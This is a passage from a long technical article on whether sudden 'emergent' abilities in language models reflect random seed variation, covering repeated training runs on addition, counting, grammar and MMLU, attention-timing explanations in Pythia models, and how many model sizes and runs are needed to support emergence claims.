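*qμ*₁ + (1 − *q*)*μ*₀,

and their variance is

*q*(1 − *q*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)² + the average variance within the two groups.

The first part of the variance can be very large. For example, if failed runs score 0% and successful ones 100%, the standard deviation is 30 points when a tenth of the runs succeed and 50 points when half do. The previous section assumed a standard deviation of 2 points, so its conclusion that noise could not produce a 40-point rise holds only for abilities that do not split runs in this way.

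The average score can rise because more runs succeed or because the successful runs get better. The most common score, called the mode, stays at the failing level as long as most runs fail and switches to the successful level once most succeed. In the same illustration, if the success probability goes from 49% to 51%, the average rises by 2 points and the mode by 100.

### Adding and counting past the training length

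An earlier version of the paper, *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), describes the largest set of experiments. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, each on one of two tasks, and tested them on examples longer than any in training.

In the counting task, the model receives two numbers and writes every whole number from the first to the second. Training sequences contained up to 30 numbers, and test sequences contained 60. In the addition task, the model trained on examples of up to 35 digits and was tested on examples of 40. It writes the sum from the last digit to the first, and a label marks each digit's place. Earlier researchers had found that these two aids let models add numbers 10 to 15 digits longer than those in training. On both tasks, an answer counts only if all of it is right.

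Zhao and colleagues varied the models' depth (the number of layers) and width separately. They increased width by adding attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. For addition, they tested seven widths from 1 to 12 heads with the depth fixed at 6 layers, and eight depths from 1 to 12 layers with the width fixed at 8 heads. By a common approximation, these models have about 0.3 million to 42 million parameters.

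At each size they trained 200 models on addition or 250 on counting, changing only the seed, for a total of roughly 5,800 models. An addition run took at most six hours on a single A100 chip, so about 190 such runs would fit in the chip time used to train one of the 3-billion-parameter models of Yamaguchi and colleagues.

At many of the sizes, the addition scores fell into a high group and a low group. Each model answered 64,000 sums, so item-sampling error is at most about 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to explain the split. The counting scores also split into two groups at some sizes.

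Zhao and colleagues then drew scaling curves in the usual way, with one model at each size. From the 250 seeds for counting, they picked the curves with the most sudden and the steadiest rise. They measured suddenness with the same BIG-Bench measure as Schaeffer and colleagues, and steadiness with a companion measure that divides the total rise by the root mean square of the steps between sizes, so that one big step lowers the value. Seed 93 produced a clear case of emergence and seed 205 an almost straight line, although both used the same recipe and training examples.

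These two curves are the extremes of 250, so they show possible outcomes rather than typical ones. The same seed gives unrelated starting values at different model sizes, so "seed 93" is not a kind of model that learns late.

### Why the most common outcome jumps

For addition, Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the test sums exactly right. They tracked the mode, the average of all runs, the success probability and the average of the successful runs as the models grew. The mode jumped at a certain size, while the other three mostly rose gradually, except between two and three layers.

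The mode matters because a single run will probably score near it. At a given size, nine out of ten single-run curves will show a failure if 10% of runs succeed, and a success if 90% do. Zhao and colleagues extend this argument to averages of a few runs, which is less convincing because if half of all runs succeed, the average of three will fall between the failed and successful runs three times out of four, at a score that hardly any individual model has.

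Adding depth and adding width may affect different parts of the mixture of successful and failed runs. In a 2024 workshop version of the work, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, extra depth mainly made success more likely, while extra width mainly raised the average score of the runs that succeeded. Most model families grow in depth and width at once, so a single curve would combine the two effects.

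### One run at each of five sizes

A calculation shows how often a gradual rise in success probability produces a sudden-looking curve. Suppose a developer trains one model at each of five sizes, with success probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A failed run scores 0% and a successful one scores 100%. The average over many runs at each size would rise in a straight line from 10% to 90%.

No single-run curve can look like that line, because every point on a single-run curve is either 0% or 100%. About 57% of the curves stay at 0% and then jump once to 100%. The jump comes at each of the two middle steps in about 20% of all curves, and at each of the first and last steps in about 8.5%. Another 41% of the curves dip at least once, with a larger model failing after a smaller one has succeeded. The remaining 2% are flat.

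The clean jumps are spread over an eightfold range of sizes if each size is twice the last, and a thousandfold range if each is ten times the last. If two developers each trained the whole family, their first successful models would be the same size only about 24% of the time. The size at which an ability "emerges" on one such curve is therefore a poor description of the recipe.

The number of model sizes also matters. The table shows the same rise in success probability, from 0.1 to 0.9 in equal steps, for different numbers of sizes. The figures are again illustrative.

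| Sizes tested | Curves with one clean jump | Curves with at least one dip | Flat curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| 9 | 19% | 81% | under 0.1% |

A sparse grid of model sizes therefore makes random success look like a consistent effect of size. Four out of five curves show a clean threshold when only three sizes are tested, so a reader has no reason to suspect luck, but four out of five contain an obvious reversal when nine are tested. Testing the sizes in between can expose this randomness even if nobody repeats a run, although a dip on its own could also have other causes, such as poor settings for one model.

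This gives a rough test for published curves. Across GPT-3's eight model sizes, scores on two-digit addition never fall by more than 0.6 points from one size to the next. If success had been neither very likely nor very unlikely at many of those sizes, the scores would probably have dropped further somewhere. Luck could still have determined the result at one or two sizes, including 13 billion parameters, where the steepest rise ends.

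### The smallest model that can succeed

One change in the experiments was abrupt even with hundreds of runs per size. At the smallest sizes, no addition model could handle the longer sums. When the models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer, a group of highly successful runs appeared. Scores did not first rise gradually and later separate into two groups, a possibility Zhao and colleagues had considered. They suggest that the change marks the minimum capacity needed to learn the task.

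Most runs at that size still failed. Success became the more common outcome only in larger models, so the two groups appear suddenly at one size and the mode jumps at a larger one. A curve with one run per size will usually miss the appearance of the two groups. In the five-size illustration, if the smallest size is also the minimum capacity, 90% of curves will show a failure there and place the threshold too high.

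To locate the abrupt change, Zhao and colleagues compared the distribution of scores at each model size with the distribution at the largest size. They used the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance dropped most sharply at the minimum capacity and changed more slowly around the jump in the mode.

When scores are either 0 or 1, this measure exaggerates changes near the largest size, because the distance between two sizes is the square root of the difference in their success probabilities. In the five-size illustration, the success probability rises by the same amount at each step, but the distance to the largest size falls by 0.12, 0.14, 0.19 and then 0.45. This bias cannot have produced the sharp drop in the addition experiment, which came near the smallest size.

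The counting task is the clearest case of a minimum depth. Models with one layer failed the long test at every width and with every seed that Zhao and colleagues tried. The same models were almost perfect on sequences of 30 numbers, so they had learned to count, but in a way that failed beyond the training length.

A finite number of runs cannot prove that success is impossible. If all 250 runs at some size fail, the success probability could still be as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. For 200 failed runs, the upper limit is 1.5%. The threshold may therefore be a very steep rise from rare success rather than a strict boundary.

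The gaps between model sizes also limit how abrupt a rise can be shown to be. Going from two layers to three makes the model about 1.5 times as large, which is a narrow gap compared with those in the early emergence curves, and this design allows no depth in between. Going from one head to two makes the model about four times as large, so the evidence for width is compatible with a rise spread over as much as 0.6 decades of model size.

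### When wider models count worse

In the counting experiments with four layers, the average score fell as the models became wider and then rose again. Zhao and colleagues separated the successful runs from the failed ones, this time counting a run as successful if it got at least 50% of the sequences right. The average score of the successful runs rose steadily with width. The overall average dropped because runs became less likely to succeed over part of the range. The success probability then recovered as width increased further.

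Researchers had seen similar U-shaped curves in large language models. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to find tasks on which bigger models do worse, but performance on most of the winning tasks recovered in still larger models tested later. The counting result shows that a falling success probability can produce such a curve, but nobody knows whether it caused these ones, because they came from a few models per size.

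Over part of the range, adding width made counting worse while adding depth made it better, so two models with the same number of parameters could have different success probabilities. If a developer changes the ratio of width to depth from one model size to the next, a plot of scores against parameter count could show a jump or dip that the change in size did not cause.

### Loss instead of exact answers

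Marking answers as right or wrong could create two groups artificially. Suppose the hardest token in a long sum gets a probability of 0.49 in one model and 0.51 in another, and each model always writes the most probable token. The first may get the whole sum wrong and the second right, although they barely differ. Schaeffer and colleagues raise this objection to many emergence claims, and it applies to both synthetic tasks.

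Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of each model's worst mistake. For every test sequence, they took the highest loss on any single token, then averaged over all *n* sequences:

error = (1/*n*) Σ (highest value of −log *p* in the sequence),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. In the example of the two nearly identical models, the values are 0.71 and 0.67, so they would land side by side and not in separate groups.

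On addition, the models still formed two groups at the sizes where their exact scores had formed two groups. On counting, the split is a little less clear. At the sizes where exact scores split most sharply, a smoothed plot of the new measure shows most models at high loss. But another continuous measure, the probability of the least likely correct token, averaged over the sequences, still shows two groups.

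The successful and failed runs thus differ in what they learned, and the marking rule did not create the difference. The check does not cover every measure. An average over all tokens would give less weight to the one position where a model goes wrong, which might make the gap between the groups look smaller. For a task like addition, however, one wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong, so it is reasonable to measure the worst token.

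### Relearning how to answer MMLU

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in a real language model, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Pretraining even the smaller one dozens of times would have been too expensive, so they took the finished models and replaced two layers with random weights that varied with the seed. These were the last attention layer and the output layer, which converts the model's internal state into token probabilities. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news articles and multiple-choice questions from MMLU's training material.

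The earlier version of the paper reports 20 seeds per mixture. The February 2026 revision uses 80, although its appendix still gives 20 for the mixtures with the larger model. If half of all runs succeed, the standard error of the estimated success probability is 11 percentage points with 20 runs and under 6 with 80.

With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the outcome depended on the share of MMLU questions in the training mixture. At 5%, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. At 20%, the runs consistently beat guessing. Raising the share of MMLU questions therefore had much the same effect as increasing the model's width or depth in the addition experiment.

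Model size also affected how often runs succeeded. With 10% of MMLU questions in the mixture, all runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model beat guessing, while only some runs of the smaller model did. Zhao and colleagues report similar results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. They also find that the MMLU runs still fall into separate groups when measured by loss instead of accuracy.

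The comparison between the two sizes is not completely fair. In the earlier version of the paper, the larger models went through the training mixture five times and the smaller ones twice, so that both would finish learning. Some of the larger models' reliability could come from the extra passes.

The larger model's runs also did not split cleanly into two groups at any mixture, although it is only three times the size of the model whose runs did on the same task. As the share of MMLU questions rose from 0.01% to 0.5%, its scores climbed from zero more continuously, and many runs gave a valid answer to some questions but not others. Zhao and colleagues speculate that the larger model still had a hidden ability to handle multiple-choice questions, which a few examples were enough to bring out.

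The Qwen experiment also differs from the early MMLU curves in the ability involved. It mainly concerns the step from giving no valid answer to giving one, and the failed runs scored near zero because they did not produce a valid option. The small GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models could already guess, and the jump in those families was from guessing to knowing some of the answers. Zhao and colleagues note that some runs in the successful group did go beyond guessing, but none of the training mixtures fully restored the original model's ability. The smaller model had scored 39.5% before the change to its last layers.

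### Two rules for forming a question

A third experiment tested English grammar. The model had to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. The correct rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary, and a simpler rule is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules move "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", so both give the right question. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves "does", but the simpler rule moves "doesn't" and produces an ungrammatical question.

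All the question examples in training were of the first kind and fitted both rules. The models also had to copy statements, some with a clause in the middle, as in the second example. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of statements with such a clause to make the correct rule easier or harder to discover. The test used only questions for which the two rules give different answers. A model that has learned the correct rule scores close to 100% on this test and one that has learned the simpler rule scores close to zero, but both do almost perfectly on questions like those in training.

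Zhao and colleagues trained models with 3 and 6 layers on this task, and they list it among the tasks on which some seeds give smooth trends and others give sudden ones. Two depths give only two points on a curve against size, so the experiment is better evidence for the split between runs than for the shape of the rise. Two groups are also unusually likely to show up on this task, because the training questions allow exactly two rules and the test separates them completely.

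### Emergence, mirage and chance

These experiments support part of each side's claims in the debate about emergence. Those who think emergence is real hold that a model acquires certain abilities only at a particular scale. The individual models partly support this, since a successful addition model has learned something that a failed one lacks, and no models with fewer than three layers fall in the success group. But above the minimum capacity, some models have the ability and others of the same size don't, so no single critical scale separates success from failure.

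On these particular tasks, runs still fall into two groups under continuous measures, which counts against Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that apparent emergence is mostly a mirage created by scoring rules. The results are more consistent with their broader suspicion that something smooth lies beneath many sudden curves, because the probability that a run succeeds changes smoothly. Detecting this requires training the model repeatedly, since better scoring of a single model cannot reveal it.

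In this account, a developer could try to extend the trend in success probability to larger sizes once some runs succeed, though the next run's outcome would still depend on chance. Below the minimum capacity, every run fails, so there is no trend to extend. Wei's point that nobody can forecast a rise from the flat part of a curve would therefore still apply to the first appearance of successful runs.

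For addition, the claim that success probability rises gradually rests on eight depths and seven widths. A curve through these few success rates doesn't show what happens between the tested sizes, just as a curve through a few scores doesn't. With 200 runs per size, the standard error of each rate is at most about 3.5 percentage points, so random error is small and the remaining uncertainty comes from the untested sizes in between.

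The MMLU jumps in GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla provide a few more data points, though very weak ones. Counting one model on each side of the jump in each family gives three failures and three successes. If half of all runs succeeded on both sides, this pattern would occur only about 1.6% of the time, so size almost certainly makes success more likely. But the pattern would occur about 12% of the time if the probability of success rose from 30% to 70% across the jump. In this illustration, three families are too few to tell whether runs succeed reliably above a threshold size or only become more likely to succeed.

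### How far the result reaches

The addition and counting models are far smaller than the GPT-3 models on either side of the MMLU jump. The experiments don't show whether the range of sizes with mixed outcomes widens, narrows or disappears at that scale. If the range for large models were much narrower than a tenfold increase in size, most published curves would include no models within it, and the choice of seed would rarely matter.

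Earlier researchers had already found large differences between seeds on addition and counting, so these tasks were promising places to look for two groups of runs, but they provide little evidence of how common such groups are. All the synthetic tests also require a model to generalize beyond its training examples. Even the one-layer counting models succeeded almost every time on shorter sequences like those they had seen in training. Benchmarks for ordinary language models, by contrast, mix many kinds of question, and van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on several of them was largely stable across seeds.

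The Qwen experiments use larger models and a real benchmark, but they randomize only the last layers instead of pretraining each model from scratch. All runs at one size share the lower layers of a single finished model, along with whatever that model learned about the test subjects. This could understate the differences between seeds, because independently pretrained models would also differ in their lower layers. It could equally overstate them, because randomizing the last layers damages a working model, and brief further training may repair the damage in some runs but not in others. Baherwani and colleagues avoid this problem by using separately pretrained Pythia models, though only small ones.

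## Why do identical setups split, and does it happen in ordinary pretraining?

Baherwani and colleagues found that ordinary pretrained models, the fifty Pythia runs, also split on some narrow skills. They attribute the split to attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens, and to when in training each run learns where to direct it.

### What attention does

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks whose layers each contain several attention heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. It then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The head's output is *SV*, where *S*, its attention pattern, is the table of weights and *V* holds the information from each token. Early in training, most patterns are close to uniform. A sparse pattern puts almost all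 the weight on a few tokens.

Some skills need two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "attention", split into the tokens "atten" and "tion", and later "atten" appears again. A previous-token head in an early layer records at each token which token came before it. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, can then find the token that followed "atten" the first time and make "tion" the likely continuation.

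### Four skills in the Pythia models

| Task | What the model must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Give the last token of a string that it has already seen once in full | Some runs at the smaller sizes never succeed |
| In-context repetition | Complete a word that appeared earlier in the text | Runs succeed early in training, even at small sizes |
| Pattern completion | Continue a numbered list | Larger models succeed sooner |
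| Indirect object identification | Name the person who receives something, as in "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" | Most runs often still fail at around 124 million parameters |

Baherwani and colleagues counted a run as successful if the finished model gave the highest probability to the correct next token on one prompt. They then found the first checkpoint in each successful run that got the answer right. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000 training steps. Runs of the same size learned the same skill at very different times, and larger models learned sooner on average.

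The results for copying depend on the prompt, so success on one prompt doesn't show a general ability to copy. All ten runs with 410 million parameters solved the main prompt, but only seven appear in a follow-up analysis limited to runs that solved several prompts. A single run also learned to solve different prompts at different times.

### Linking the attention pattern to the skill

To test whether attention caused the sudden success, Baherwani and colleagues gave the same prompt to a run's first successful checkpoint and the checkpoint just before it. In the earlier checkpoint, they replaced one head's attention weights *S* with the later checkpoint's weights *S*′ and changed nothing else, so the head's output became *S*′*V*. They repeated this for each head to find the 16 whose replacement most raised the probability of the correct answer. Replacing the attention weights of all 16 together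 recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints.

This is good evidence that attention was the last thing missing in the runs that succeeded. But the two checkpoints are close together in training, so the rest of the earlier model may already have been ready. The test also requires a later checkpoint that can do the task, so it doesn't show whether the runs that never succeeded lacked only the right attention pattern.

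Artificial tasks with a known correct pattern help explain why learning is so sudden. In one, a model receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 new ones, each showing whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd or even. A head that attends to only two of those three bits doesn't improve the prediction, because the third is equally likely to make the sum odd or even. During training, the loss stayed level for long periods and fell abruptly when heads began attending to all three bits for another output. Models trained with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times.

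When each output depended on eight bits, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. With its attention biased towards the correct bits, it learned the task in under 1,000. The model therefore had enough capacity for the task, but had not found the pattern without the bias.

Adding heads improved results on this task, possibly because each head is another chance to find the pattern. Adding layers did not help, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps. Adding parameters does not always speed up learning, so it can matter how a developer enlarges a model.

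### Learning before the budget runs out

These results suggest a simple explanation for the split. Let *T* be the step at which a run of size *N* learns a skill, and let *B* be the number of steps in its training budget. The seed makes *T* random. The success probability is the chance that the learning time falls within the budget:

*q*(*N*) = P(*T* ≤ *B*).

Runs fall into two clusters because each learns the skill abruptly. In the Pythia models, the probability of the correct answer typically jumps between two neighbouring checkpoints, which are about 0.7% of training apart. If learning times were spread evenly over training, only about one run in 140 would end in the middle of its jump, and the rest would have either learned the skill or not yet started. If larger models tend to learn sooner, more of them learn the skill before training ends, so the probability of success rises with size.

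As an illustration, suppose that a run which has not yet learned the skill has the same small chance of learning it at every step. Learning times then follow an exponential distribution with some mean *τ*, and

*q* = 1 − e^(−*B*/*τ*).

The table assumes that the mean learning time halves whenever model size doubles. This would happen if each head had an equal and independent chance of learning the pattern and the number of heads grew in proportion to model size.

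| Relative size | Mean learning time (in training budgets) | Success probability | Success probability with twice the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 22% | 39% |
| 2 | 2 | 39% | 63% |
| 4 | 1 | 63% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 86% | 98% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 98% | almost 100% |

In this example, the success probability rises from 10% to 90% as model size increases 22-fold, or 1.34 decades. Training for twice as many steps has the same effect as doubling the size. If a developer also trains larger models for more steps, the rise is steeper because *B* grows while *τ* shrinks.

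The rise is gradual only because learning times vary widely between seeds. If all runs of one size learned the skill within a factor of 1.3 of each other, and learning time were inversely proportional to model size, the success probability would go from 0% to 100% over a 1.3-fold range of sizes. A curve with one run per size would then show nearly the same threshold regardless of seed. The timing explanation is therefore compatible with either a gradual or a sharp rise, depending on how much learning times vary.

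### Would failed runs succeed with longer training?

All the Pythia runs with 160 and 410 million parameters eventually solved the copying prompt, but at different times. If training had stopped earlier, some of them would have counted as failures.

We don't know whether the smaller runs that were still failing at step 143,000 were late or permanently stuck, because Baherwani and colleagues did not train them any further, and we can't tell from the success rate alone. In the illustration, 39% of runs succeed at the second size because the others are late, and doubling the training would raise the figure to 63%. But the rate would also be 39% if the other 61% were permanently stuck, in which case doubling the training would change nothing.

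Zhao and colleagues provide evidence that runs can get stuck. They trained their addition and counting models until performance on the training examples had converged, and their grammar models for 600,000 steps, yet the runs still split. In the grammar task, a failed run had often learned a wrong rule that fitted every question in the training examples, so more of the same examples would do little to change it. Such a run could still recover late, because networks sometimes start to generalize long after they have fit their training data, which researchers call grokking.

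Models are probably more likely to learn to copy late in ordinary pretraining, because strings keep repeating in ordinary text and a model that can't copy them keeps making avoidable errors. However, Zhao and colleagues suggest that skills compete for limited capacity in small models, and that the starting weights and the order of the data influence which skills a model learns. A run that had used its capacity for other skills might not learn to copy even with much more training.

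Extending the failed Pythia runs would help distinguish these possibilities. Developers usually shrink the training adjustments gradually towards the end of a run, so a fair test would need to increase their size again or plan for a longer run from the start.

### Skills that every run learns early

Larger models do not learn every skill sooner. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied when induction heads form in 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The number of training steps before they form is approximately

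*U* = e^13.26 / (*b*^0.37 *c*^0.62),

where *b* is the number of text sequences in a batch and *c* is the maximum number of tokens in each. Adding model size to the formula had no detectable effect (*p* = 0.97). For the Pythia models, which used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 400 steps, or 0.3% of training.

The timing also varied little between seeds. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with three seeds in each of six settings. If their published figures are base-10 logarithms, as the values imply, the standard deviations were only about 2% to 16% of the learning time. The evidence on size is less complete, because they trained models only up to 350 million parameters and took the larger ones from Pythia, with one run per size.

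The timing explanation is consistent with these results. If every run learns a skill in the first 1% of training, nearly every finished model will have it, regardless of seed or size. Runs split only on skills that usually take about as long as the full training run, or longer, to learn. This fits the Pythia results, where even small models learn in-context repetition early but some never learn to copy a whole string.

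Previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token before the current one, also appear at a regular time. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined nine Pythia seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared at around step 1,000 in every run, somewhat earlier in the larger models, and a single curve of attention against training step fitted all the runs with an *R*² of 0.95. Runs that never learn to copy are therefore unlikely to fail because they have no previous-token head. A more likely cause is something that develops later, such as the head that finds the right token to copy.

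### Forecasting when a run will learn

Even if learning times are random, an early sign inside the model might show how far a particular run has progressed. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this with 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seed. The models learned an artificial language containing repeated passages. Howe recorded when each model's previous-token head passed a fixed strength and when the model became clearly better at predicting repeated text.

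The runs whose head formed first were almost always the first to learn the skill. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, was 0.977, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.911 to 0.995. The head typically formed 975 steps before the run learned the skill, a lead of about 15% of the total learning time. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it typically triggered only 50 steps before the skill was learned, even with a threshold chosen in hindsight.

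Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast range 300 steps wide, and each of the other 15 learned the skill within its range. Howe then kept the rule fixed, and the forecasts were right for 10 of 10 new runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 in a different artificial language.

The paper also includes 15 models that could not learn the skill, ten trained on text without any repetition and five with only one layer. None set off a false alarm. But in another language, designed to make previous-token heads useful for other reasons, all ten models that could not learn the skill set off the alarm. These false alarms disappeared when the alarm required an early improvement in the model's predictions as well as a previous-token head. Howe calls the resulting false-alarm rate "certified", which is too strong, because with no false alarms in ten runs the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95%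 confidence level.

The timing forecasts are well supported within this small setting, but they do not explain why some identical runs succeed and others fail. All 30 runs learned the skill, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Other models failed because Howe had made the skill impossible or useless for them, not because of an unlucky seed. The latest run took only 1.31 times as long as the earliest, and predicting step 6,525 for every run would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. Forecasts based on the early head reduce this error considerably, but there was little variation to predict.

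The amount of warning also depends on the training settings. Halving either the learning rate (which sets how large each adjustment is) or the batch size more than doubled the time between the head appearing and the skill appearing. Howe therefore replaced the fixed 975 steps with a proportion, based on 80 runs in which the signal typically came 84% of the way to learning the skill. This rule then worked on five new runs. Howe recorded predictions in advance, but in his own public code repository rather than an independent registry. The results still need replication by another group, and on a skill other than induction.

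Published Pythia checkpoints also show that a model can lose a skill. In one 70-million-parameter model, the score of the strongest induction head fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, less than a quarter of the way through training. Baherwani and colleagues assume that a run keeps a skill once it has learned it, and report that this held on their tasks. If the assumption is wrong elsewhere, some runs that lack a skill at the end may have had it earlier, and longer training could cause more runs to lose it.

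### Steady averages and split skills

Van der Wal and colleagues found that the same Pythia runs that split on copying had largely stable benchmark accuracy. Both can be true because a broad benchmark combines many skills, and a run that lacks one may have another.

Suppose a benchmark score depends on 100 skills worth 0.4 points each, and every run has an independent 50% chance of learning each skill. The total score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 400 skills worth 0.1 points each, the standard deviation would be 1 point. Yet on a test of any one skill, about half the runs would fail.

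This cancellation works only if the skills are fairly independent. If many skills relied on the same head, a run without it would fail at all of those skills, and the average would also vary widely. The stable Pythia averages therefore suggest that no split affects a large share of the benchmark questions at once, but they don't show how many small splits there are.

Training loss hides splits in the same way. In Zhao and colleagues' Qwen experiment, the runs' overall training losses formed a single smooth cluster, but their losses on MMLU questions did not. A developer who saw the expected loss and normal average scores would have no sign that a particular skill was missing.

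### What remains untested in larger models

None of these studies tests narrow skills across repeated pretraining runs of models with more than 410 million parameters. The larger models in the study by Aoyama and colleagues were each trained only once, so the study can't show how often other seeds would fail.

If the timing explanation holds at larger sizes, models with billions of parameters should learn simple copying long before training ends, whatever the seed. Splits should appear instead on harder skills that models of that size only just have time to learn. Testing this would require several full training runs at the same size. It is unclear whether attention would still be the main obstacle, because the Pythia tasks are elementary, whereas a test such as MMLU also requires factual knowledge.

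The checkpoints of a single large run could help show whether a smaller model lacks a skill because of an unlucky seed. If the skill appears suddenly in the last few percent of the large run, a run with another seed might well not have learned it in time. If it appears in the first few percent, an unlucky seed is much less likely to explain why a smaller model trained for just as long lacks it, unless learning times vary enormously.

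## How many sizes and how many runs does a claim of sudden emergence need?

The number of model sizes and runs needed depends on what researchers mean when they call an ability emergent. They may mean that bigger models do better, that performance climbs over a narrow range of sizes, or that no model below some size can do the task at all.

To show that models of size *B* do better than smaller models of size *A*, researchers need enough runs at both sizes to rule out luck, but they don't need any sizes in between. If size made no difference, all three larger models would outscore all three smaller ones about one time in 20. With five models of each size, this would happen one time in 252.

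To show that the rise takes less than a factor *r* in size, a study needs several runs at each of two sizes less than a factor *r* apart, with the smaller models scoring near the floor and the larger ones near the ceiling. It also needs a still larger model to show that scores have levelled off. Retraining the GPT-3 models of 13 and 175 billion parameters a hundred times each would still not show whether the rise takes a doubling or a tenfold increase, because the two sizes are about 13 times apart.

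The claim that no model below size *N* can do the task is the hardest to support. It requires many runs just below *N*, and even those can show only that success is rare. Researchers must also rule out poor training settings and too little training as reasons for the failures. An ability is usually defined as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, which amounts to this claim. A curve with one run at each of a few sizes barely supports the first claim.

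### How close together should the sizes be?

If no step between neighbouring sizes contains more than a quarter of the total rise, the curve must pass through at least three intermediate scores and cannot look like a single jump. The tanh formula for a logistic curve gives the spacing that guarantees this. For a transition width of *w* decades and a gap of *d* decades, the largest possible step is tanh(1.10 *d*/*w*) of the total rise. Setting this equal to a chosen share *s* and solving for the gap gives

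*d* = *w* · ln((1 + *s*)/(1 − *s*)) / ln 9.

For a limit of a quarter, *d* is 0.232*w*. If the transition width is one decade, neighbouring sizes can differ by a factor of 10^0.232, or about 1.7. If the width is a factor of two, they can differ by a factor of 2^0.232, or about 1.2. The table gives illustrative results for other limits.

| Largest step allowed (share of total rise) | Spacing ratio for a width of two decades | For a width of one decade | For a width of a factor of two |
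|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 10 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| One quarter | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| One tenth | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.07 |

These limits are hard to meet. In the Qwen3 family, the widest gap between adjacent model sizes is a factor of 2.8, which could contain up to 46% of a rise spread over a tenfold increase in size.

Nobody knows in advance how wide a transition will be, and a fine grid across a whole model family wastes most of its models on sizes where the score is flat. The GPT-3 family covers a 1,400-fold range of sizes. Keeping every score increase between neighboring models under a quarter of the total rise would take 15 models if the rise spans a tenfold increase in size, and 46 if it spans a doubling.

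Working in two passes takes fewer models. Suppose a developer covers a thousandfold range with seven models, each about 3.2 times the size of the last, and finds nearly all of the rise in one gap. Adding three sizes inside that gap reduces the spacing there to a factor of 1.33, which is just about close enough for a rise half a decade wide, the width implied by GPT-3's two-digit addition scores. The study needs ten models, whereas the same spacing over the whole range would need 25. If one step still contains most of the rise, the developer can divide that gap again.

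The developer chose the gap for the second pass because it had the biggest jump, and an unlucky run at its lower end or a lucky one at its upper end may have contributed to that jump. Both end sizes therefore need to be rerun with new seeds. The new sizes should also keep the model family's ratios of depth to width and of training text to parameters, since altering either could change the score by itself.

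Closer sizes also produce smaller steps, which are harder to measure. If the total rise is 20 points, a step covering a quarter of it is 5 points. On a 300-question test with a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. A finer grid may therefore need a longer test or several runs per size to distinguish the steps from noise.

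### How many runs at one size?

A few runs are enough when scores form a single tight cluster. For example, Aoyama and colleagues needed only three seeds per setting because the time at which induction heads form varied little from seed to seed. Their formula fitted about equally well for every seed.

Three runs can score similarly even when the scores at that model size form more than one cluster. If only a tenth of all runs at some size succeed, three runs will all fail 73% of the time, and a researcher might conclude that models of that size lack the ability. Three runs will all succeed just as often if a tenth of all runs fail.

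Let *q* be the success probability at some size. The chance that *n* independent runs all fail is (1 − *q*)^*n*. At the 95% confidence level, *n* failures rule out only those values of *q* for which this chance is below 5%, so *q* could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs, all failed | Highest success probability still compatible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
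| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Most early scaling curves have only a single failed run at each small size, which is compatible with a success probability of up to 95%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires 5 runs if half of all runs succeed and 29 if a tenth do.

It is easier to show that models of a given size can do a task than that they can't, because one success too large to be test noise is enough. But one success doesn't show that most models of that size can do the task, since it is compatible with a success probability as low as 5%. The 160-million-parameter Pythia models succeeded at the copying task in all ten runs, and even that is compatible with a probability as low as 74%.

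The Pythia study by Baherwani and colleagues trained ten runs at each of five model sizes. The standard error of a success rate is therefore at most 16 percentage points, so the study can easily distinguish 20% from 90% but not 50% from 70%. Despite the number of runs, the sizes are far apart. The widest gap, from 160 to 410 million parameters, is a factor of 2.6 and could contain 42% of a rise that spans a tenfold increase in size.

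The most useful runs for testing a claim that no model below *N* can do the task are at the size just below *N*. If success becomes more likely with size, much smaller models are expected to fail anyway, so their failures are little evidence about models just below *N*.

### Pooling runs from different sizes

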